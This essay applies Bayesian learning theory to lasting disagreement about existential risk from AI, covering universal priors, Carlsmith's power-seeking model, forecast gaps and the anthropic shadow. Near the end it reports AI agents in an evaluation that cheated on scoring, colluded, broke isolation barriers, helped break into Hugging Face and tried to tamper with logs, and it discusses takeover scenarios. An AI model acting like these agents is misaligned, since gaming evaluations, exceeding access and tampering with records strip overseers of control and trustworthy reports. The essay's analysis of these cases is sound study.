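A list of hypotheses can also leave out the truth because the other side is learning. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer applied the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to players in a repeated game. They assumed that each player gives positive probability to every event that the players' real strategies could produce. This holds if each player's opinion contains a "grain of truth", a positive weight on the opponent's actual strategy. Under this assumption, the players learn to predict each other, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

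A game of matching pennies shows how hard the condition is to meet. In each round, Ada and Ben each show heads or tails. Ada wins if they match, and otherwise Ben wins. Suppose each assumes the other picks heads with some fixed, unknown chance, and begins by leaning slightly towards heads. Ada then always plays whatever Ben has played more often, and Ben plays the opposite of what Ada has played more often. Ada plays heads once, tails five times, heads nine times, tails 13 times, and so on, and Ben's runs lengthen in the same way. Each comes to think the other's next move is close to a fair coin toss, though that move nearly always repeats the last one.

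Neither player's list included an opponent who keeps count, although each player kept count because of their own list. John Nachbar's objection to Kalai and Lehrer is that this problem is general. As Miller and Sanchirico report it, if players agree on a list of possible strategies, the best replies to that list may not be on it. Forecasts about AI may have the same problem, since companies and governments act partly on what they expect from each other.

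### A prior over every computable process

The boldest remedy for an incomplete list is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Each process that a computer program can simulate gets a positive weight, which halves with every extra bit in the length of its program. The universal mixture is the weighted sum of all their forecasts:

M(data) = w₁ × ν₁(data) + w₂ × ν₂(data) + …

None of the terms is negative, so M(data) is at least as large as the true process's own term, which is its weight times the probability it gives to the data. The same holds for every process on the list, so M dominates them all and can't give zero probability to anything the true process makes possible. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies, with M in Ada's role and the true process in Ben's. M's forecasts almost surely merge with the true probabilities, where "almost surely" means with probability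 1 under the true process rather than under somebody's opinion.

The first limit is that no program can calculate M. A program can approximate M from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't determine how close it has come. A computable substitute would lose the guarantee, because for any computable forecaster we can write a program that always outputs whichever of two results the forecaster rates less likely. That sequence is computable, yet the forecaster never gives the next result more than a 50% chance, however much of the sequence it has seen. M also doesn't solve Nachbar's problem, since a player who uses M isn't computable and so isn't on M's list. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a larger class of players that does contain its own best replies, but an ordinary program still can't simulate those players.

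M also depends on the choice of programming language, or reference machine, because a process with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice makes no difference in the long run for someone who only watches and forecasts. But if that number is 1,000, the weights the two languages give to the same process can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

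The choice of prior can matter forever for someone who must also act. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal mixture to choose its actions. They showed how to pick a reference machine that gives great weight to worlds where any departure from a particular routine ends all reward. As long as the routine brings in enough reward, the agent never departs from it, and so never learns that departing would not end all reward, even though its mixture includes the true world.

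### Carlsmith's six steps

Published arguments about AI risk use much shorter lists. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke one kind of catastrophe into six steps that would all happen by 2070. The steps involve AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

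| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
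| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain and keeps the other probabilities gets about 10%.

The six steps cover takeovers that are fast or slow, carried out by one system or thousands, with almost any technical cause that gives a system the wrong objectives. The model leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those that people cause on purpose, such as a small group seizing permanent control with the help of obedient AI systems. It also leaves out the scenario that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no system tries to seize power.

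Carlsmith saw part of this gap and suggested adding perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps, though he called the adjustment especially unprincipled. The addition is in effect a small catch-all hypothesis. It has a probability but no likelihoods, so no observation can raise or lower it through ordinary Bayesian updating.

Two reviewers of the report disagreed about what else is missing from it. Nate Soares, who put the risk at well over half, argued in a 2022 essay that catastrophe is "disjunctive", meaning that a good outcome requires several things to go right and a failure in any one of them is enough for ruin. A chain of steps that must all happen leaves out these alternative routes. David Thorstad, who put the risk far below 1%, thought the report lacked a good argument that AI systems would seek power on the scale it describes. Evidence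 about how AI systems behave could help with Thorstad's objection, which concerns the weight on a hypothesis already listed, but it can't help with Soares's until someone writes the missing routes down.

Diaconis and Freedman recommended looking for such gaps with what they called the "what if" method, in which you invent data before any arrive, work out the posterior, and see whether you would accept it. Suppose that by 2045 AI systems do exactly what their owners want and run most companies and ministries, while voters and workers have lost most of their influence. This would be strong evidence against Carlsmith's third step. If that step's probability fell from 40% to 10%, the product of all six would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. Two people who used only the six steps would then agree that the danger was shrinking, even as the world came to look more like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

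## How much evidence agreement would take

Suppose both groups have every relevant hypothesis on their lists and always agree on the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence. The wash-out argument then depends on its fourth and fifth premises: that the observations settle the question and that enough of them arrive before anyone has to decide what to do. How demanding these premises are depends on how far apart the groups start.

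The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, by the end of its 2023 study, the median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in the sceptical group and 20% in the concerned group. These are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of about 208. As with Ada and Ben, shared evidence never changes this factor, so the two probabilities can be close only near 0% or 100%.

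| Likelihood ratio for catastrophe | Sceptical group | Concerned group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 |
| 82,000 | 99.0% | 99.995% | 1.0 |

Evidence for catastrophe widens the gap between the groups' probabilities before narrowing it. The gap is largest at a likelihood ratio of about 58, when the probabilities are 6.5% and 93.5%. Both groups have then raised their odds by the same factor, but someone who saw only those two probabilities might think they had read the evidence in opposite ways.

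To come within one percentage point of each other, the groups need a likelihood ratio of about 82,000 in favour of catastrophe, but only about 25 against it. Each bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds, so these ratios are about 16 bits and under 5 bits. They differ because the sceptical group starts very close to zero. If the evidence points towards safety, only the concerned group has to move far, from 20% to 1%. If it points towards catastrophe, the sceptical group has to move from 0.12% to 99%, which takes 9.7 bits to reach 50% and another 6.6 bits after that.

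The two groups can also still disagree substantially when both think the risk is close to zero. After evidence of 25 to 1 against catastrophe, one group thinks the risk is about 1 in 100 and the other about 1 in 20,000. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that difference could affect how much a government should spend on prevention.

People can agree on what to do well before they agree on the probability. Suppose both groups think a certain safety measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 1%. The sceptical group passes 1% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8.4, or about 3 bits. The same evidence raises the concerned group's probability to 68%, so the groups agree on the measure while their probabilities are still 67 percentage points apart.

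Fay and Gus's safety tests give a rough idea of the time involved. Suppose that AI systems fail 20% of these tests if a catastrophe is coming and 5% if not, and that both groups accept those figures. The groups would typically need about 81 tests to come within one percentage point of each other if a catastrophe is coming, and 34 if not. At one test a month, that is about seven years in the first case and three in the second. At one test a year, the 81 tests would run past 2100. The tests would have to be independent, since ten failures with a single cause are little more informative than one. Real evidence may be much weaker. The Institute expected one of the best near-term cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap.

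### A limit on total forecasting error

Someone who starts with a low probability for the truth can still learn to forecast well, and a theorem limits how much error they make along the way. Suppose that a forecaster's prior is a weighted list of processes, and that the true process has weight w. For each observation, the forecaster's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the true probabilities. The expected total of these errors, over an endless stream of observations, is at most

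ln(1/w)

Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) presents this result assuming only that the true process is on the list. The observations don't have to be independent, and their pattern can change over time.

The proof is short. As with the universal mixture, the forecaster's probability for any record is at least w times the true process's probability. The true process's probability divided by the forecaster's is therefore at most 1/w, and the logarithm of this ratio is at most ln(1/w). That logarithm is a sum with one term per observation, and each term's expected value is the forecaster's error on that observation.

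The limit is 6.7 nats for w = 0.0012 and 1.6 nats for w = 0.2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Dividing the weight by 167 raises the limit only about fourfold. The 6.7 nats equal 9.7 bits, the amount of evidence that takes someone from 0.12% to 50%.

If the true process is deterministic, the limit becomes a maximum number of mistakes. Leike points out that whenever the forecaster picks the wrong outcome, they must have given the right one a probability of at most one half. The forecaster's probability for the whole record therefore at least halves with each mistake, but it can never fall below w. On yes-or-no questions, someone who starts at 0.12% can make at most nine mistakes, and someone who starts at 20% can make at most two.

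If chance does play a part, the limit still implies that a forecaster who starts at 0.12% will be wrong by ten percentage points or more on an average of at most 336 yes-or-no questions. The theorem limits only the average, but Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag prove similar limits that hold with high probability on a single run in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013).

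These limits may understate how hard it is to correct a sceptic, because w is the weight of one exact process, while 0.12% is the sceptic's total probability for every kind of AI catastrophe. If a sceptic divides that total evenly among a thousand detailed scenarios and one of them is true, w is 0.0000012 and the limit is 13.6 nats, only about twice the limit for a w of 0.12%. If the unknown is a continuous quantity such as a coin's bias, there is no fixed limit, but Hutter shows that the total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

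A more serious problem is that the theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose that the true process leads to a catastrophe in 2070, and that until then it gives every observation the same probability as the sceptic's other hypotheses do. The sceptic's forecasts are then perfect for decades, but the evidence leaves the sceptic's probability of catastrophe at 0.12%. All 6.7 nats of error that the theorem allows come from a single observation, the catastrophe itself.

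Even when informative observations keep coming, a small total error doesn't guarantee steady progress. Leike notes that someone who forecasts a computable sequence with the universal prior makes only a limited number of mistakes, but that their confidence in the right answer approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

The limit also assumes exact conditionalization. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies trained models that approximate a Bayesian forecaster. If η is the total divergence between the two, averaged using the Bayesian's own probabilities, the limit gains an extra term proportional to η/w. The approximation can be very poor in a world that the Bayesian thinks improbable, because that world hardly affects the average. An η of 0.01 bits raises the limit by about 2% for someone who gives the truth a weight w of 20%, but by about 86% for someone who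 gives it 0.12%. If people's reasoning resembles such an approximation, small lapses could raise the limit far more for those who initially gave the truth the least weight.

### What each side expects the evidence to do

Like Ada and Ben, a sceptic who conditionalizes can't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average. This also limits how likely they can think they are to ever change their mind. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, implies that someone whose probability is now p can give at most a p/b chance that it will ever reach b. Someone at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.24% chance that they will ever reach 50%, whatever evidence they expect to see. For someone at 20%, the limit is 40%.

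To see why, suppose the sceptic plans to stop watching as soon as their probability reaches 50%. Their average probability when they stop must still be 0.12%, because stopping early doesn't change the average. If they expected to reach 50% more than 0.24% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 0.12%. *SCARCE* (2026) sets out the same argument formally.

The true chance is usually below Ville's limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the difference. One reason for the difference is that a probability can jump past the threshold. If the sceptic hears nothing relevant until the question resolves, their probability goes straight from 0.12% to either 0% or 100%, so the chance of passing 50% is only 0.12%.

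Ville's inequality provides a check on what people say would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic says that a certain kind of AI incident would raise their probability of catastrophe to 50%, and that such an incident has a 5% chance of happening. That scenario alone contributes 2.5 percentage points to their current probability of catastrophe, so their estimate today can't coherently be 0.12%. They must raise that estimate, think the incident much less likely, or admit that it would raise their estimate less than they said.

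The two groups also disagree widely about how likely the sceptic is to be persuaded. If both are sure that the evidence will eventually settle the question, the concerned forecaster gives at least a 20% chance that the sceptic's probability will one day pass 50%, while the sceptic gives at most a 0.24% chance. The concerned forecaster can't attribute much of that 20% to misleading evidence. The sceptic needs a likelihood ratio of 832 to reach 50%, and if no catastrophe is coming, the likelihood ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. The form of Ville's inequality in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) then limits the chance of it ever reaching 832 to at most 1 in 832.

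On average, the sceptic expects the concerned forecaster's probability to fall from 20% to 0.12%, and the concerned forecaster expects the sceptic's to rise from 0.12% to 20%. Each therefore expects the other to do most of the moving, if upward and downward moves are allowed to cancel out. The concerned forecaster can't predict which way their own probability will move, but they expect it to move 32 points on average, compared with 20 points for the sceptic's, because 20% is far from both 0% and 100%.

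We could use Ville's inequality to test a forecaster's record if they had tracked many questions. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) illustrates the inequality with a gambler who restarts the same game many times. Only a small fraction of the runs will ever cross a high threshold, even if each run goes on forever. Similarly, someone who starts at 0.12% on thousands of unrelated questions should reach 50% on no more than about 1 in 417 of them. If it happens much more often, their starting probabilities were too low. We can't check this frequency for existential catastrophe from AI, because it is a single question.

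### A question that resolves only once

In the coin examples, forecasts converged because the tosses were repeated, and even then full agreement took a long time. QuantEcon estimates that the distance between its sceptic's and optimist's forecasts of the whole future is about 5.85/√n after n tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Reducing that distance to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

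The question of whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 is resolved only once, when the catastrophe happens or the date passes. Extinction would leave no observers, so unless a catastrophe leaves some survivors, people can only ever observe that none happened, and everyone alive in 2101 will agree on that.

That agreement would be weak evidence about which group had estimated the risk better. The sceptical group gives survival a probability of 99.88%, and the concerned group gives it 80%, so survival favours the sceptical group's estimate by a ratio of 1.25, or about a third of a bit. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible would then give the sceptical group's estimate a probability of about 56%. A ratio above 25 would require 15 independent Earths to all reach 2100 safely. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's estimate by a ratio of 167, but few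 people, if any, would be alive to observe it.

Years of safety before 2100 are even weaker evidence. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the period, each safe year would contribute about 0.004 bits. Many concerned forecasters expect most of the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, and on that view a safe year before such systems exist is hardly evidence at all.

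### What survival so far shows

People also disagree about whether survivors can learn anything from having survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the historical record makes catastrophes look rarer than they are, because observers exist only where no catastrophe has killed everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe.

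In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a hundred such planets, fifty would have no eruption, and humanity would survive an eruption on five of the other fifty. Only five of the 55 planets still inhabited, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. People who estimated the risk from how often eruptions appear in the record would put it 5.5 times too low. If nobody could survive an eruption, every inhabited planet would have no eruptions in its record, however dangerous its volcanoes were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

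Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this argument leaves out half the evidence. Survivors know what their record contains, but they also know they have survived for a long time, which is more likely if eruptions are rare.

To check this with the same numbers, suppose a planet has survived for 11 million years with one eruption, and its inhabitants wonder whether the chance of an eruption per million years is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving that long is about 281 times as probable at the lower rate. Given that they survived, finding one eruption in the record is about 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate, the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

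The two effects combine so neatly for a general reason. If the chance of an eruption is P and the chance of surviving one is Q, the probability of a particular record with k non-fatal eruptions in n periods is

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor doesn't depend on P, so it can't favour one value of P over another. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses. On this view, survivors should estimate the rate of eruptions as they would the bias of a coin. Even if no one could survive an eruption, a long record with no eruptions would be good evidence that they are rare.

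A critic might object that survivors could not have observed anything else, just as a person who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones. Thomas answers with a thought experiment about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that its volcanoes are fairly safe. Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history, so he should draw the same conclusion. The fact that he could not have had different evidence doesn't make his evidence any weaker.

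The forum essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. People there who see a blue sky may have an unusual history, but if they can already read the historical record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour.

Thomas admits that one step is controversial. When the number of people who will ever live depends on a chance event, a person can't always match their probabilities to the known chances both before and after learning who they are. Thomas thinks the probabilities should match the chances in ordinary situations, once the person knows who they are. Someone who insists that they match before then could reach a different answer about Jack and Jill.

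Thomas's reply is persuasive for anyone who conditionalizes on all their evidence. It helps less with AI than with volcanoes, because the Earth has had volcanoes for billions of years, while nobody has yet lived alongside AI systems far more capable than people. Ćirković and colleagues note that deep history seldom contains information about hazards that people create. So even if past survival is good evidence, we have very little of the kind relevant to AI.

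### Near misses and smaller harms

One reply is that smaller failures can supply the missing data before a catastrophe happens. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), for example, examines 22 incidents involving AI agents. In 13 of them, according to the reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. In the largest, about 1,200 agents used an unintended communication channel, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reports are often incomplete, and for nine of the incidents they don't show whether the agent could have completed its task by permitted means.

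Estimating the risk of catastrophe from such incidents requires an assumption about how the two are linked. In Thomas's example, Jack counts non-fatal eruptions to learn how often eruptions happen, but he already knows what share of all eruptions are fatal. He couldn't have learned that share by counting, because every eruption in a survivor's record is non-fatal. The corresponding number for AI is the chance that an incident grows into a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

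Ćirković and colleagues also consider a model in which this chance is unknown. If people start out thinking every value equally likely, their average estimate after surviving k disasters is 1/(k + 2). After 22 AI incidents, they would estimate about a 4% chance that the next one destroys humanity. Hardly anyone would accept this figure, because most of these incidents probably had no chance of ending the world. The figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption and treating all incidents as alike.

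Small and large harms can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer relative to how much people use AI, while the largest losses from a single incident are growing. An insurer who looked only at the number of incidents would think the risk was falling, even if rare, very severe losses were coming to dominate the total.

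A common way to estimate the frequency of rare disasters is to fit a curve to small losses and extend it to large ones. Suppose losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1, so that incidents a million times as costly are a million times as rare. With only 22 incidents, the estimated exponent would have a standard error of about 0.21. An error of that size in either direction would raise or lower the estimated frequency of the largest losses by a factor of about 19. The high estimate would therefore be about 360 times the low one, a larger gap than the factor of 208 between the two groups' odds.

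More incidents would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show that the same curve continues up to catastrophe. Ćirković and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with asteroids. Researchers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from smaller ones, but it is unclear where to begin the extrapolation, and long-run averages can hide changes over time. For AI, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as an open question how far we can extrapolate from warning shots to more serious losses of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) studies failures of larger control systems that contain an AI component. It argues that these cases point to features likely to contribute to a broader loss of control, but it distinguishes them from a general loss of control over frontier AI.

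An incident could even lower the odds of catastrophe, if it leads developers to fix a flaw before systems become more dangerous. Its effect depends on whether the same cause could produce a much larger failure, and on how people respond. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks an incident doubles the odds, while a sceptic thinks it leaves them unchanged. They then disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the prior, and the factor between their odds grows from 208 to 416.

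## Evidence that each side reads through its own theory

An incident that doubles a concerned forecaster's odds of catastrophe may lower a sceptic's odds, because people noticed the failure and fixed it. Premise 3 of the wash-out argument holds, because both forecasters saw the incident, but premise 4 is in doubt, because they disagree about what the incident is evidence for.

### When one finding moves two people in opposite directions

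Suppose Ada thinks a claim is no more likely than Ben does, and neither is certain that it is true or false. Nielsen and Stewart show that a piece of evidence lowers Ada's probability and raises Ben's exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for Ada and above 1 for Ben. This follows from the rule for updating odds. The condition also covers any finite body of evidence, since it can be treated as a single event.

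Their example is an election with four candidates, two from each party. Two polling experts start with different opinions and then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries.

| Candidate | Party | First expert before | First expert after | Second expert before | Second expert after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 2 | North | 25% | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
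| 3 | South | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 4 | South | 25% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |

The first expert thinks the North party has nominated its weaker candidate, and lowers the probability that the party wins from 41.7% to 33.3%. The second thinks it has nominated the strongest candidate in the race, and raises the probability from 58.3% to 66.7%. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 for the first expert and about 1.43 for the second.

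The first head in the opening coin example also widened a gap, but both people raised their probabilities and the ratio between their odds stayed at nine. Here that ratio grows from about two to four.

Evidence can even make people disagree about a question on which they first agreed. Suppose two people think a coin is fair, but the first gives some unrelated claim a probability of 10% and the second gives it 90%. Both put the probability that the coin and the claim will "match", meaning heads and true or tails and false, at 50%. If the coin lands heads, the first person's probability of a match falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Either way, they now differ by 80 percentage points.

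Many psychologists had taken such polarization as proof of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, work out when it is consistent with Bayesian reasoning. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

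Jern and colleagues consider people who agree on which facts influence which, and how strongly, but start with different opinions about some of the facts. If those facts can affect the evidence only through the disputed hypothesis, everyone's belief in the hypothesis must move in the same direction. If another fact affects the evidence separately, as the colour of Smith's pieces does, people's beliefs can move in opposite directions, either apart or towards each other. Any set of relationships between the facts that allows one also allows the other.

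This may explain the result of the best-known experiment on the subject. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed.

In one of the explanations that Jern and colleagues suggest, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. If the experts are right, 90% of studies reach the correct result. If they are wrong, their bias makes both results equally likely. Two conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Because Alice thinks most experts probably disagree with her, this evidence raises her probability of deterrence from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who has the opposite opinions on both questions, goes from 20% to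 about 12%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't show that the participants were irrational, not that the participants reasoned this way. The pattern also isn't rare. When the researchers drew probabilities at random for relationships that permit it, between 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs moved apart.

The closest parallel to AI that Jern and colleagues discuss is a 1991 study by Scott Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters thought even a safe plant would inevitably have breakdowns but could contain them, while opponents may have thought a safe plant wouldn't break down at all.

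These models don't cover predictable drift in opinion, because a standard Bayesian can't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that real opinions often do drift predictably, for example when people choose a community and can foresee that it will change their politics. *Rational Polarization* argues that such drift can be rational, but only by giving up the standard assumption. A sceptic who already knows they will find next year's AI incidents reassuring, whatever those turn out to be, is therefore not updating as premise 1 requires.

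### Endless signals about a hidden state

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that such differences can last forever, even if evidence keeps accumulating, everyone sees all of it, and no one rules anything out.

In the simplest model from Acemoglu and colleagues, two people try to learn whether a hidden state is A or B, and each observation is either *a* or *b*. In the standard version, both people know how often *a* turns up in each state, say 75% of the time in state A and 25% in state B. As observations accumulate, the combined likelihood ratio in favor of the true state grows without limit, so both people learn the state. Acemoglu and colleagues study what happens if the two people are slightly unsure of those percentages.

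Let f_A be the density that describes Ada's opinion about the chance p of an *a* in state A, and let f_B do the same for state B. Both are continuous and positive everywhere between 0 and 1. If the first n observations contain r *a*'s, then

P(record given A) = ∫ pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ × f_A(p) dp

As n grows, the factor pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ becomes a narrower and narrower spike, centred on the observed share r/n, which approaches the long-run share ρ. Only the value of f_A near ρ then matters, so the integral is close to f_A(ρ) times the area under the spike. For state B it is close to f_B(ρ) times the same area. The area cancels when we divide, and

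limiting odds on A = prior odds on A × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

The whole infinite stream therefore counts as one piece of evidence, the long-run share. Its likelihood ratio is finite, so Ada's prior always affects her posterior. If Ben has different densities, he gets a different likelihood ratio from the same stream.

Suppose Ada starts with a probability of 2/3 for state A, and Ben with 1/3. An observation matches the state if it is *a* in state A or *b* in state B. Ada is 99% sure that observations match between 74% and 76% of the time, and Ben is 99% sure that they match between 79% and 81% of the time. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all possible match rates. The table gives their probabilities for state A if exactly 75% of the observations are *a*.

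| Observations | Ada | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33 |
| 40 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| 400 | 99.97% | 98.3% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 76% | 24 |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | 34% | 66 |
| No limit | 99.99% | 33.3% | 67 |

For the first few hundred observations, Ben can put the difference between 75% and 80% down to chance, so he reads the *a*'s as strong evidence for state A. After 2,000, he can no longer do so, and he concludes that the observations don't work as he thought. Under his leftover 1%, a share of 75% is equally likely in either state, so he returns to his prior. If the share were 80%, Ben would learn the state and Ada would return to her prior. If it were 60%, both would return to their priors. Whatever the long-run share, they end up at least about 33 points apart.

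Both can foresee this. Before the first observation, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other won't.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For every standard model in which people know how the observations relate to the state, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to that certainty under which both people are nearly sure that their opinions about the state will end up at least some fixed amount apart. If their priors also differ, their opinions end up apart on every sequence of observations in which the share of each observation settles to a long-run value. With a little uncertainty about how observations relate to the state, each person stays confident that they will learn the state themselves, but may no longer be confident that the other person will.

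They also prove that the temporary agreement in the table is typical. If people agree in the standard model and the added uncertainty is small enough, their opinions become very close and stay that way for as long as you like, even if they later separate. Close agreement after 400 shared observations is therefore weak evidence of lasting agreement.

The theorem shows only that some small uncertainties have this effect. If Ada and Ben had the same densities and the same priors, for example, they would always agree. In another version of the model, the result depends on how quickly each person's density falls away from their best guess. If the density falls as fast as a normal curve, opinions still converge as the uncertainty approaches zero.

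If each person's density falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance from their best guess, small differences about what the evidence means lead to little expected disagreement. Suppose Ada and Ben both start at 50%, but Ada's best guess is that observations match the state 60% of the time and Ben's is 90%. With a density that falls as the square of the distance, each expects a final gap of about 26 points. If their best guesses are 75% and 85%, the expected gap is under 3 points.

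The slow decline is natural for someone who doubts their own model. Acemoglu and colleagues compare such a person to a weapons inspector, who would take radioactive residue at three sites as a sign of a secret nuclear programme, but residue everywhere in the country as a sign of a faulty detector.

### Agreeing on everything observable

These results are consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Ada and Ben both give positive probability to every range of rates in either state, so their opinions about the stream are mutually absolutely continuous. Their forecasts merge, and after 2,000 observations each expects about 75% of the next thousand to be *a*. They disagree only about which state is producing the observations.

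Liang explains why the stream can't settle this. An endless run of *a*'s could come from state A with observations that always match the state, or from state B with observations that never do. A long-run share of 75% *a*'s could mean state A with a matching rate of 75% or state B with a rate of 25%. Every event in the stream has the same probability under both possibilities, so no statistical method can separate them. The evidence is incomplete, and premise 4 fails even though premises 1 to 3 hold.

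In the opening example of a coin from one of two mints, the tosses obviously contain no information about the mint. Here, both people expect to learn a lot from the observations.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that the hidden fact is often what people care about. Economists judging a policy want to know what it will do, not just what other researchers will estimate. For AI, the stream of evidence consists of test results, incidents and everyday use. The hidden fact might be what a model is disposed to do in a situation that hasn't arisen, such as having a real opportunity to take control. Two people could make identical forecasts of every test score and still disagree about what the model would do in that situation.

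### A failure that people catch and repair

Suppose we record each year whether people catch and repair a serious AI failure. The invented probabilities below depend on whether a catastrophe is coming and on which of two views of safety is correct. One view is that safe systems seldom fail, and repaired failures are early signs of worse ones. The other is that technology becomes safe through failure and repair, and the failures to worry about are the ones nobody catches.

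| | If safe systems seldom fail | If safety comes from repair |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe is coming | 60% | 30% |
| No catastrophe is coming | 20% | 60% |

A concerned forecaster and a sceptic accept every number in this table. The concerned forecaster starts with a 20% probability of catastrophe and an 80% probability that the first view is correct. The sceptic starts with 0.12% and 20%.

For the concerned forecaster, the probability of a repaired failure is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%, if a catastrophe is coming, and 28% if not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so the forecaster's probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to about 33%. The sceptic's figures are 36% and 52%, a ratio of about 0.7, so the sceptic's probability falls from 0.12% to 0.08%. The concerned forecaster's odds of catastrophe go from 208 times the sceptic's to about 580 times.

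More years of the same evidence would not fix this. Suppose repaired failures occur in 60% of years, independently of each other. Both people will eventually rule out the table's entries of 20% and 30%, but the two entries of 60% will always fit the evidence equally well. The concerned forecaster's probability of catastrophe approaches 50% and the sceptic's approaches 0.03%, even though they come to agree that next year has a 60% chance of a repaired failure.

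The largest AI incident of July 2026 can be read either way. AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to the investigation, their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

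A concerned forecaster can point out that the agents cooperated without permission, broke through barriers meant to keep them apart and tried to interfere with the records of their actions. Many accounts of an AI takeover include all three. A sceptic can reply that the agents were trying to get a good score rather than gain power, that at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join in, and that outside investigators had published an account by the end of August.

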